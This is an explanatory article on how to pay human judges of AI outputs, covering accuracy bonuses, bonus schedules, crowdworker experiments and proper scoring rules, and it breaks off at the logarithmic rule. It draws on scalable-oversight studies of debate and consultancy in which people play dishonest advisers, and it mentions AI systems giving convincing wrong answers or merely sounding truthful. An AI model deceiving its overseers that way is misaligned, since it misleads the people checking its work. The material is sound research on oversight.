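# Paying human judges of AI outputs: flat pay, accuracy bonuses, scoring rules and paid rationales

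## What judges of AI outputs do and why their pay matters

A judge of AI outputs is a person who decides whether an AI system's answer is correct, or which of several answers is correct. Developers depend on judges when training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people score or rank a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those scored highly. Researchers also hire judges for experiments that test whether people can supervise AI systems that have more information than they do. These judges may be students, freelancers or crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

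Researchers have to decide how much to pay human judges, and for what. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with the help of AI, and found that only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the findings. When a crowdworker plays a doctor or a loan officer, the decisions don't affect a real patient or borrower. Kaur and colleagues note that money can replace those stakes as the main reason to do the task well.

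### Why people judge answers they cannot fully check

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers have to learn what people want by asking them many questions about particular cases. People will answer some of those questions badly because they have biases and often lack the relevant knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, for example, can depend on both medicine and law. Some problems, such as designing a city's transit system, take more working out than one person can manage. Irving and Askell also expected advanced systems to give plausible-sounding answers that are wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

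*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training on their ratings produces a model that merely sounds truthful. Researchers have therefore proposed procedures that give the judge help, usually from AI systems that may themselves be unreliable.

Such a procedure is hard to test because it is meant for questions that nobody can answer independently, so nobody can tell whether the judge got them right. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. The experimenters hide these correct answers, called the answer key, from the judge.

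Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, based their experiment on a version of this idea called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In sandwiching, the AI model is more capable at the task than the non-experts who supervise it, but less capable than a group of experts, who check the results only at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with existing test questions that had published answers.

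The researchers then need a way to keep the judge ignorant. They can choose specialist exam questions, or ask about a long story and limit the reading time, as Bowman and colleagues did by allowing five minutes for stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They can also withhold the story, as Michael and colleagues did.

Irving and Askell add that a question with a known answer is useful only if the wrong answer is plausible and the judge can check something. If the wrong answer is implausible, the right one wins however weak the judge is. Their example of a task where the judge can check nothing is a debate over a coin flip that only the debaters saw. Some questions are also ambiguous, and a few have the wrong answer marked as right, so Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. A judge whose pay depends on the answer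 key is paid for agreeing with it, even when it is wrong.

### Debate and consultancy on one question

Two procedures are common in this research. In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which in experiments is wrong about half the time. Michael and colleagues ran both on the same question, with people playing the AI systems, and published the transcripts. They hand-picked these transcripts as interesting cases, so the example shows how the procedures run but is not evidence of how well they work.

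The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet spy in the science fiction story "The Cool War", sells small arms to two Cubans in Stockholm. According to the answer key, he wants to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans. The wrong answer was that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation. The software highlighted quotations in yellow so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate.

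The judge began at 50% for each answer. In the first round, the honest debater quoted a passage about the Cubans' arrest, the discovery of their weapons, and their complaint that a Russian had framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favoured "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer, partly because of a mistaken belief that the honest debater had not mentioned arms. The debater protested, and the judge apologised and moved to 60% for the scapegoat answer. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99% for the correct answer.

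In the consultancy, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer. The judge was suspicious and worked hard, asking for the story's opening and closing passages, demanding the evidence a defender of the other answer would use, and eventually refusing to consider any quotation that was not in yellow. The consultant cooperated throughout, even conceding that the police had arrested the Cubans and describing how Pashkov pocketed their invoice, but never mentioned where the invoice ended up. After the consultant's eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that evidence might still be hidden.

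The case for "trouble for the Americans" is an example of a persuasive wrong answer, an incorrect answer backed by arguments or evidence chosen to make it convincing. The line about disturbances near the United States really is in the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had argued for and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to make convincing. Judges in such an experiment read arguments by people who earn money by misleading them.

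### What pay can and cannot buy

The most obvious reason pay matters is that it can affect how hard judges work. Under flat pay, a judge receives a fixed amount per task, session or hour, whatever their answers. An accuracy bonus is extra money for each correct answer, or for a correct share above some threshold. A judge deciding whether to reread a passage will care about the marginal incentive, which is the extra pay they can expect from a little more effort. If rereading would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 70%, and a correct answer earns a dollar, rereading adds ten cents to the judge's expected pay, whereas under flat pay it adds nothing. But people also work hard for other reasons. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues earned at least $20 an hour with no direct reward for correct answers, and the researchers had the impression that all of them made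 a serious effort.

Pay can also encourage judges to report their confidence honestly. The percentages in the Pashkov example are credences, the probabilities that judges assign to an answer being correct. The consultancy judge was wrong at 60%, and someone relying on that verdict would know to check it, but they would have no such warning if the judge had been wrong at 99%. An ordinary accuracy bonus gives judges no reason to report credences carefully, because a correct choice earns the same at 55% as at 95%. Researchers therefore use a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays judges for their stated credence so that they maximise their expected score by reporting their true credence.

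A judge can report a credence honestly and still judge poorly. Judges are well calibrated when their stated credences match how often the answers prove correct, so about 80% of the answers they give 80% turn out right. Good calibration doesn't make a judge good at the task. If there are two answers and each is equally likely to be right, a judge who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing between them.

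Researchers may also pay for a rationale, which is a judge's written reason for a judgment or the passage marked as its basis. Writing takes time, and a judge paid only for verdicts has little incentive to do it well. A rationale can help researchers distinguish a correct answer based on the evidence from a lucky guess. At the end of the Pashkov debate, the judge explained that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story than the opponent's, and that the opponent had not contested it.

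Accuracy bonuses and scoring rules both require an answer key. If researchers have no key for most of their questions, they can mix in gold questions, whose answers they know, without telling the judges which ones they are. They can also use peer prediction, which scores a judge's report against other judges' reports.

No payment scheme can give a judge knowledge or evidence they lack. Bowman and colleagues describe participants who accepted confident, plausible, false claims from an AI model because they knew little about the subject and had few ways to check. A larger bonus would not have taught them the subject, and it would not have shown the consultancy judge the missing half of the invoice story.

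How much evidence a judge can get by trying harder depends, however, on the rules of the experiment. A judge who reads a finished transcript can only reread it, while one who can question the consultant may, with persistence and some luck, ask for the right page. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds, which was too short to find the evidence. The most a bonus could achieve therefore differs between experiments.

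### How pay can distort a finding

In an invented example, attentive judges pick the correct one of two answers 90% of the time after a debate and 70% of the time after a consultancy. If half the judges in the experiment click at random, that half is right 50% of the time under either procedure, so the researchers measure 70% for debate and 60% for consultancy, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20. More generally, if a share *g* of the judges guess, the measured gap is (1 − *g*) times the real one. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many judgments, so an experiment sized for the real difference could easily report that there is none.

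Judges may also be more careless with some procedures than with others. If one procedure gives them more to read, bored judges may skim more, and that procedure could score lower even if it is the better one.

Careless judges can also make a procedure look better than it is. Many studies use AI advice that is usually right. If the advice is correct in nine cases out of ten, a participant who accepts all of it scores 90% without judging anything. In a consultancy experiment, however, someone who always agrees with the consultant is right only about half the time, by design. Following AI advice when it is wrong is called overreliance. Researchers have to measure it separately on the cases where the advice is wrong, because an average over all cases hides it.

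Unusually motivated judges create a different risk. The judge who questioned the consultant through eleven speeches was very patient. A contract worker with a long queue of cases and the same pay whatever the verdict would probably have stopped sooner, and might well have been more confident in the wrong answer. If a procedure protects judges from persuasive wrong answers in tests that use only keen judges, a company that uses it with hurried staff will get less protection than the published figure suggests.

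### Best-case and typical-worker studies

Whether keen judges are a flaw in an experiment depends on what the researchers want to know. A best-case study measures how well a judge can do with a given procedure, while a typical-worker study measures how well the people who would actually do the job will do it. Irving and Askell raise both questions. They ask how skilled people are as judges "by default", when picked at random and untrained, and they hope that researchers might find or train "superjudges", comparable to the small group of amateur forecasters who proved much better than their peers at predicting world events.

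Michael and colleagues wanted their debates to come as close as practical to play in which neither side can improve by changing its strategy. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of a university debate team. Judges learned the correct answer after every session so that they could correct their habits, and a leaderboard ranked them by score. But the researchers paid judges by the hour whatever their score, and later suggested that some may have stopped debates too early because another round took time and effort that the scoring did not account for.

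Bowman and colleagues needed people who could stand in for non-experts, so they left out the results of two of their ten participants, who would have been the first people to hire in a search for superjudges. One seemed unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, and both did well enough without the AI model to show that they already had what it was supposed to provide.

For a best-case study, it makes sense to offer a large marginal incentive, along with practice, feedback and enough time, since any remaining laziness will hide what the procedure can do. For a typical-worker study, researchers should copy the pay and time pressure of the job they have in mind, even if that means flat pay and little reason to be careful. This is hard to do, because a hospital doctor, for example, has patients, colleagues and a licence to think about, and a bonus of a few dollars to a crowdworker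 is a weak substitute. Kaur and colleagues therefore advise researchers, as the first step in their guidelines, to decide what behaviour they want from participants before setting the amount of pay.

The choice also affects how to interpret a disappointing result. If practised, well-paid judges with plenty of time still accept persuasive wrong answers, ordinary staff will probably do no better, and the likely cause is the procedure or the judges' lack of knowledge. If crowdworkers on flat pay accept them, the procedure may be at fault, or the workers may not have read the arguments, and it's impossible to tell which from their accuracy alone.

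## Flat pay and bonuses for correct answers

### A model of effort

A judge who can earn a bonus for a correct answer still has to decide how long to keep reading. Economists describe this decision with a simple model. The judge receives base pay *w* for the task and a bonus *b* if the answer is correct. Effort, *e*, could be the number of seconds the judge spends on the question. The probability of a correct answer after that much effort is *p*(*e*), and *c*(*e*) is what the effort costs the judge in boredom, tiredness and money they could have earned elsewhere. The judge's expected gain from the task is

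*w* + *b* · *p*(*e*) − *c*(*e*)

It makes sense to continue as long as one more second adds more to the expected bonus than it adds to the cost. The judge stops when the two are equal:

*b* · *p*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

Here *p*′(*e*) is the rate at which accuracy rises with effort, and *c*′(*e*) is the rate at which the cost rises. The left side of the equation is the marginal incentive. Base pay does not appear because the judge receives it whether or not the answer is correct, although it can affect whether they accept the task. Under flat pay *b* is zero, so a judge who cared only about money would answer without reading anything.

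An invented example shows how the size of a bonus affects reading time and accuracy. A judge chooses between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Reading raises accuracy towards a ceiling of 90%, and every 42 seconds of reading halves the remaining gap. The judge values their time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second. With a bonus of 40 cents for a correct answer, even the first second of reading adds only about a quarter of a cent to expected pay, which is less than the judge's time is worth, so the judge guesses. With a $1 bonus, the judge reads for 42 seconds and reaches 70% accuracy. With $2, the judge reads for 83 seconds and reaches 80%, and with $4, 125 seconds and 85%. Each further doubling of the bonus adds the same amount of reading but half as much accuracy as the previous doubling, and no bonus can raise accuracy above 90%.

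Real judges don't know their own *p*(*e*), so they act on their beliefs about it. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, a study of people making decisions with AI advice, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) cite expectancy theory, a psychological theory which holds that people make an extra effort only if they expect it to improve their performance and expect the better performance to earn them more.

This is a problem when a wrong answer feels right. In *Incentives*, Collins gives a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5 and the bat costs 105.

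A person who is 99% sure of the intuitive answer believes that checking could raise their chance of being right by at most one percentage point, which is worth one cent if the bonus is a dollar. Similarly, a judge convinced by a wrong answer has no reason to expect much from checking, even though the gain may be large.

### How Parrish and colleagues paid their judges

In the single-turn debate study, Parrish and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.15 per question plus a $0.40 bonus for each correct answer. They kept the base pay low and the bonus generous to discourage guessing. A judge with 65% accuracy would expect to earn $0.15 + 0.65 × $0.40 = $0.41 per question. At 90 seconds per question, that comes to $16.40 an hour, the figure Parrish and colleagues give.

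The hourly figure is an average, and the incentive to spend extra time on a question was much weaker. Someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time and earns an average of $0.35 per question. If each guess takes 15 seconds, that comes to $84 an hour with an endless supply of questions. A careful judge who spends another 75 seconds per question and reaches 65% accuracy earns only 6 cents more, or $2.88 an hour for the extra time. Even at 74% accuracy, about the best average in any of the study's conditions, the extra time would pay $4.61 an hour. For it to pay $16.40 an hour at 65% accuracy, the bonus would have to be about $2.28 per correct answer.

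Most judges tried anyway. Parrish and colleagues included catch trials, questions that anyone paying attention should get right, and the median judge answered 88.9% of them correctly.

The researchers had screened the judges. To apply, a worker needed at least 5,000 completed tasks on Mechanical Turk and an approval rating of 98% or more, meaning that employers had accepted nearly all of their work. Applicants therefore had a good record to protect. They then took a short reading test that paid $2, plus $1 for passing. Of the 400 who took it, 249 scored above the 90% threshold, and 194 of those went on to judge.

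A careless judge could also lose access to the work. About one question in ten was a catch trial, and the researchers excluded anyone who had answered at least five and got fewer than 60% of them right. A guesser would reach the fifth catch trial only after about 50 questions, having earned around $17.50 in under 13 minutes, and would then still have an even chance of passing. Only 6.2% of the judges lost access.

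The supply of questions was limited too. Each question needed only three judges in each condition, and nobody could judge the same question in two conditions, so a guesser could not have earned $84 an hour for long. Finally, the researchers told judges after each answer whether they had been right, hoping this would help them improve and stay interested. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points between a judge's first ten questions and last ten.

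Because all the judges had the same bonus, screening and feedback, the study cannot show how much each of the three contributed. But the arithmetic suggests that the 40 cents was not a judge's main reason to spend another minute on a question.

### Bonus schedules

Payment schemes that cost the same can create very different marginal incentives. One paper in the review by Kaur and colleagues paid participants $1 for completing the study and $5 more if their accuracy was above 65%. With 20 questions, a judge would need 14 correct answers to earn the $5. A judge with a 65% chance of answering each question correctly would earn it about 42% of the time, so the bonus would cost the researchers $2.08 on average. The table compares this threshold bonus with three invented alternatives that cost about the same for that judge.

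| Schedule | Terms | Expected gain from raising one answer from 65% to 75% | Expected bonus from guessing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus per answer | 16 cents for each correct answer | 1.6 cents | $1.60 |
| One question drawn at random | $3.20 if the answer to that question is correct | 1.6 cents | $1.60 |
| Reward and penalty | 35 cents gained or lost on each answer | 7 cents | $0 |
| Threshold | $5 for 14 or more correct answers | 9.2 cents | $0.29 |

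A bonus for each correct answer is easy to explain and gives every judge the same incentive to improve, whatever their skill. But most of the money pays for answers that a guesser would also get right.

Paying for one randomly drawn question has the same expected value, but it lets the researchers advertise a larger prize. Kaur and colleagues describe a study that offered $1 for one randomly selected prediction. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, thought random payment worked about as well as paying for every choice, at least when the choices were simple, and might work better if people overestimate their chance of selection. They also wanted more careful tests. A tired judge with 100 questions to answer may well skip one because it will almost certainly not be drawn.

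Penalties widen the gap in pay between a right answer and a wrong one, which is why the marginal incentive in the table is so much larger. One scheme found by Kaur and colleagues paid participants 5 cents for a correct prediction and took away 2 cents for an incorrect one. If judges can skip questions, penalties also affect which ones they answer. With a reward of 10 cents and a penalty of 30 cents, answering is worthwhile only if a judge is more than 75% confident, and a judge who dislikes risk will want to be surer. University ethics committees tend to object to experiments in which participants lose money. Camerer and Hogarth said this was why researchers did not know how the effects of losing money differ from those of earning it.

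A threshold gives judges who are close to it a strong incentive. The improvement worth 9.2 cents in the table is worth only a third of a cent to a judge who gets 90% of the other questions right, because that judge will almost certainly earn the $5 anyway. Judges who can see their score can stop trying once they have 14 correct answers or can no longer reach 14.

Thresholds can also reward risk-taking. Suppose ten answers all depend on whether one adviser is honest, and the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is. Accepting or rejecting all ten gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, while accepting five and rejecting five guarantees five correct answers. Both strategies have the same expected pay if the judge earns a bonus for each correct answer, but only the all-or-nothing strategy can earn a bonus that requires at least seven correct answers.

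This problem is worse with prizes for rank. Suppose ten judges see the same evidence, which makes answer A 70% likely and answer B 30% likely, and those who choose correctly share a $10 prize. If the other nine choose A, a judge who also chooses A has a 70% chance of winning $1, for an expected 70 cents. A judge who chooses B has a 30% chance of winning the whole $10, for an expected $3. The prize therefore rewards a judge for giving an answer they think is probably wrong. It also does little to motivate people who think they have no chance of winning. Camerer and Hogarth note that economists avoid such tournaments because in theory they encourage risk-taking, though few researchers had checked whether they do so in practice.

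### What researchers pay participants now

The review by Kaur and colleagues covers studies up to November 2023. Of its 97 papers, 52 mention a bonus, and in 47 of these the bonus came on top of base pay. Most commonly, bonuses rewarded performance, usually measured by accuracy. Some researchers instead paid a fixed bonus for finishing an extra task such as a survey. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the size of a bonus.

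Thirty-six papers describe using pay for a particular purpose, most often to simulate the stakes of a real decision. Other purposes were to encourage attention and motivate performance. Very few papers tested whether the pay had the intended effect. Of the 12 that discuss the possible effects of pay, some mention it only as a limitation or as a possible explanation for a result. A few studies deliberately varied the payment. One found that rewards affected overreliance, and another found that the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model, at least over the narrow range it tested. The tasks and measures differed too much to combine these findings.

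Only five papers discuss how researchers explained the payment scheme to participants. If judges do not understand a bonus, it cannot affect their effort in the way the model predicts. One team included a question about the reward structure in a comprehension test. Another told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thoroughness, and then paid everyone. Some researchers may have taken more care over pay than their papers show, but readers of most of these studies cannot tell whether the bonus made any difference. The best evidence on the effect of bonuses comes from experiments unrelated to AI.

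### Laboratory experiments on pay and accuracy

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of performance pay, including none. The most common result was no effect on average performance. Pay helped most often in judgment and decision tasks where people could do better by trying harder, and it made performance worse in a few tasks. Introducing a small amount of performance pay was more likely to have an effect than increasing an existing payment. They warned that they had not collected the studies systematically and that some of the experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect. Counting null results from such experiments can make pay look less effective than it is.

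In one experiment in the review, bonuses increased people's effort on both recall and recognition tasks but improved recall much more. In 1992, Libby and Lipe showed people 28 controls that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Some participants received a flat $2, while others also earned 10 cents per correct item and could win one of five $5 prizes. The second group worked about three minutes longer. When participants had to recall the controls from memory, those offered bonuses remembered 12.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for the flat-pay group. When they only had to recognise the controls in a longer list, the averages were 16.3 and 15.8.

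Pay makes little difference if people are already doing almost as well as they can. In a 1968 experiment on repeating and altering strings of digits, participants' pupils widened when more money was at stake, a sign of greater mental effort. Their accuracy did not improve, because they were already getting 88% right with low incentives. Pay can also make little difference when a task is too hard. Samuelson and Bazerman asked people to bid for a company in a notoriously difficult problem, and bidding with real money did not improve the bids.

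Extra effort can even reduce accuracy. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants predicted which of 20 students had won honours, using the students' grades and a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Participants without an incentive mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who could earn 10 cents a prediction tended to use their own judgment instead, and got 63% right. Camerer and Hogarth expected many of the findings that incentives do harm to be controversial, and suggested trying to replicate them.

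Higher pay often reduced the variation between participants, even when the average stayed the same. Camerer and Hogarth attribute this largely to fewer extreme results from people who weren't thinking or trying. A bonus that stops some judges from clicking at random is therefore useful even if it doesn't improve the judgments of those who were already careful.

Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, tested the effect of very small bonuses. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test. They chose questions on which scores would depend mostly on effort. Every student received 60 shekels for taking part, and each of four groups of 40 had a different bonus per correct answer. Rydval and Ortmann, in *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, give the exchange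 rate at the time as 3.5 shekels to the dollar, which makes the smallest bonus about 3 cents and the largest about 86 cents.

| Bonus per correct answer | Average correct out of 50 | Students with fewer than 16 correct | Average among the ten best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 | 43.0 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 of 40 | 40.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 | 45.5 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 | 45.0 |

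The students with the smallest bonus did worse than those with no bonus, which the effort model cannot explain. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that offering money changes how people see the situation. Without a bonus, the students may have worked out of interest or a sense of obligation. Once they were paid for each answer, they may have compared the pay with the effort and found it too low, or even insulting.

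Much of the drop came from students who gave up. Eight students in the group with the smallest bonus had no correct answers, compared with four in the group without a bonus. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, the averages for these two groups are 30.7 and 33.1, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. Even with all students included, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the bonus had no effect, so the experiment is weak evidence that the smallest bonus does harm. The evidence that a bonus of 1 shekel works better than one of 0.1 is much stronger.

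Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern when pairs of high-school students collected money for charity. Pairs with no commission collected 239 shekels on average, pairs offered a 1% commission collected 154, and pairs offered 10% collected 219. People who set the pay may not expect this. Another 53 students were told they would earn 1 shekel for each question a test-taker answered correctly, and could choose to pay the test-taker either 0.1 shekels per correct answer or nothing. Forty-six chose to pay the small bonus, which cost them money and was likely to lower the score.

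Rydval and Ortmann reanalysed the test results to compare the effect of pay with that of ability. The median scores of the groups with bonuses of 0.1 and 1 shekel differed by 13 correct answers, the largest difference between any two groups. Within the 1-shekel group, the gap between a student a quarter of the way up the ranking and one three-quarters of the way up was also 13, and the gap between the worst and best students was 34. Rydval and Ortmann attribute differences within a group mainly to ability. Some students may have tried harder than others for the same pay, but the results still suggest that choosing judges carefully could matter at least as much as choosing the bonus.

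### Experiments with crowdworkers

Judges in AI experiments are often crowdworkers. Unlike students in a laboratory, they can do many tasks in a day and can lose their pay for a task if the employer dislikes their work.

In two experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2009, Mason and Watts found that workers who were paid more completed more tasks but did not do them any better. They also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers who were paid less. However, a quota, which pays for completing a set of items, produced better work at a lower cost than an equivalent piece rate, which pays for each item.

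Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, tested incentive schemes on a task closer to judging, in which crowdworkers answered questions about a website's content. Their slides, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, list 14 schemes, including rewards and penalties for accuracy, bets on one's own accuracy, a tournament, and a personal appeal with a photograph. Most had weak effects. The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), and the two best schemes added almost half a correct answer. Both made workers' pay depend on other workers' answers. Because the study tested so many schemes, the best two probably owe part of their lead to luck, and the true improvement may be smaller.

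The result looks discouraging for ordinary accuracy bonuses, but workers could earn only 3 cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents, as *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) points out. The paper also discusses an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents produced work of the same quality. The base payment there was 1 cent, so even the smallest bonus was four times the base payment and may have been enough to get workers to do their best. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it could not show whether having one helped.

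Ho and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker looked for spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words, to which the researchers had added 20 mistakes. All the workers had accepted the task for 50 cents. The researchers then told one group that they would receive an extra $1 if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. They told a second group that they would receive the extra $1 regardless, and told a third group nothing about a bonus. They also told half the workers in each group that finding at least one mistake would guarantee their base pay.

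Among workers without the guarantee, those who could earn the performance bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those with no bonus. Workers who received an unconditional $1 also found 1.3 more, although under the effort model an unconditional payment should have had no effect. The researchers first considered whether workers were returning a favour after a pleasant surprise. To test this, they announced the money before workers accepted the task in a later experiment, but this made no difference.

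Their preferred explanation is that flat pay on Mechanical Turk still depends partly on quality, because workers know they can lose the payment and some of their approval rating if an employer rejects their work. They don't know how good the work has to be, so they are more careful when they stand to lose more money. The results with the guarantee support this explanation. With no bonus, workers who knew that finding one mistake was enough found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without the guarantee. With the unconditional dollar, they found 1.3 fewer.

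In the model, the worker's income includes *w* multiplied by the chance that the employer accepts the work, and that chance rises with effort. Raising *w* can therefore increase effort without any bonus. The risk of rejection probably also affected the judges in the single-turn debate study, who needed a very high approval rating to take part. It would not affect judges whose pay is guaranteed.

Paying everyone another dollar still costs more than paying only those who meet a target, and in this experiment the results were no more accurate. Ho and colleagues found that a wide range of thresholds worked if the bonus was large enough. The improvement was modest, since workers found 1.3 more of the 20 mistakes, and finding spelling mistakes is much simpler than weighing two arguments. In an experiment by Harris that is closer to what judges do, workers rated how well résumés fitted a job description.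 Bonuses based on an expert's ratings increased both their accuracy and the time they spent.

### Do bonuses help only when effort improves accuracy?

Ho and colleagues argue that performance bonuses improve quality only in effort-responsive tasks, meaning those a person can do better by working harder. In the effort model this is almost true by definition, because if *p*′(*e*) is zero, no value of *b* gives the judge a reason to continue. The claim therefore needs to be tested against experimental results.

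The researchers compared four tasks, using the time workers spent as a measure of effort. Workers who spent longer did better in the tasks where bonuses helped, but not in the others. Four tasks are not many, but the pattern agrees with the difference between recall and recognition in Libby and Lipe's experiment, and with the lack of improvement in very easy or very hard tasks.

Even when effort improves performance on a task, a bonus may not. Effort improved scores on the test that Gneezy and Rustichini used, and participants scored higher with bonuses of 1 or 3 shekels, but not with the smallest bonus. The bonus has to be large enough to be worth the extra effort. People also have to direct their effort well, which the participants who gave up a good formula for their own judgment did not do. Similarly, a judge of AI outputs might reread an argument and find it more convincing, when the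 time would have been better spent checking a quotation.

A bonus can also raise accuracy by changing who does the work, even if no one works harder. In the single-turn debate study's scheme, a judge with 90% accuracy expects to earn 51 cents a question and a guesser expects 35, so good judges have more reason to sign up and stay. Holstein and colleagues cite research on crowdsourcing contests in which the reward structure affected who took part. Experiments like the one by Ho and colleagues assign the bonus after workers have accepted the task. This isolates the bonus's effect on effort but rules out most of its effect on who takes the job, which also matters to an employer.

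Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers check in advance whether a task is effort-responsive by seeing whether workers who take longer do better. Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between time taken and accuracy among their judges. They also tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with an earlier group, and accuracy hardly changed. On this evidence, a larger bonus would have done little to raise the judges' accuracy, which also did not improve when they could read the debaters' arguments.

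Neither check is conclusive. Comparing fast and slow workers confuses effort with ability. A skilled reader may be both quick and accurate, which can hide the benefit each person would get from spending longer. The time-limit check is weak because judges in the main study typically took about a minute of the 90 seconds allowed, so a longer limit would not have affected most of them.

How the judges spent their time may have mattered more. In a survey after the study, judges who said they had read the quoted passages were significantly more accurate than those who said they had not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. But the people who read the passages may have been better judges to begin with. To find out, researchers would have to assign judges at random to different bonuses and record what they read as well as how long they took. If a larger bonus led judges to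 open more of the quoted passages but did not make them more accurate, their accuracy would be limited by the evidence or by their ability to use it.

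## Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

An accuracy bonus gives judges a reason to pick the right answer but not to say truthfully how sure they are. To get honest credences, researchers have to make pay depend on the credence a judge reports, but the most obvious way of doing this encourages judges to exaggerate their confidence.

### Why pay in proportion to credence fails

Suppose a judge divides 100% between two answers, A and B, and earns one cent for every percentage point on the answer that proves correct. A judge who reports 70% for A earns 70 cents if A is correct and 30 cents if B is. If the judge really believes A has a 70% chance of being correct, this honest report earns an average of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cents. Reporting 100% for A earns 100 cents if A is correct and nothing if B is, which averages 70 cents, so the judge gains an average of 12 cents by claiming to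 be certain.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a three-outcome version. A friend believes tomorrow is 70% likely to be sunny, 20% likely to be cloudy and 10% likely to be rainy. An honest forecast scores 0.54 on average, while a forecast of certain sunshine scores 0.70.

The same thing happens at every level of confidence. If the judge's true credence in A is *p* and the reported credence is *r*, the expected pay in dollars is

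*p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) · *r*

When *p* is above one half, 2*p* − 1 is positive, so each extra point of reported credence raises the judge's expected pay, and the judge maximizes it by reporting 100%. When *p* is below one half, the best report is 0%. When *p* is exactly one half, every report earns 50 cents on average, so the judge has no financial reason to report *p* honestly. Researchers who paid this way would learn only which answer each judge thought more likely, and might mistake a slight preference for certainty.

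### A test for honest scoring rules

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Flat pay is proper but not strictly proper, because every report earns the same amount. The same is true of an ordinary accuracy bonus, which doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Neyman uses "proper" to mean strictly proper, and calls rules that are proper but not strictly proper "weakly proper".

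To test a rule for a two-answer question, let *f*(*r*) be what it pays a judge who placed credence *r* on the answer that proves correct. If A is correct, the judge earns *f*(*r*), and if B is correct, *f*(1 − *r*). The expected pay is

*p* · *f*(*r*) + (1 − *p*) · *f*(1 − *r*)

Raising *r* slightly earns the judge more if A is correct and less if B is. The expected pay changes at the rate

*p* · *f*′(*r*) − (1 − *p*) · *f*′(1 − *r*)

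Judges maximize their expected pay by reporting their true credence *p* if this rate is positive whenever the report *r* is below *p* and negative whenever *r* is above it, because expected pay then rises until *r* reaches *p* and falls afterwards. Payment in proportion to the reported credence fails this test because *f*′ is always 1, so the rate is 2*p* − 1 whatever the report.

The best-known proper rule is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. On a scale from 0 to 1 its formula is

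*f*(*r*) = 1 − (1 − *r*)²

Here *f*′(*r*) is 2(1 − *r*) and *f*′(1 − *r*) is 2*r*. The rate becomes 2*p*(1 − *r*) − 2(1 − *p*)*r*, which simplifies to 2(*p* − *r*). This is positive when *r* is below the true credence *p*, zero when they are equal and negative when *r* is above *p*, so no other report does as well as the honest one.

The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the credence on the correct answer:

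*f*(*r*) = log₂(*r*)

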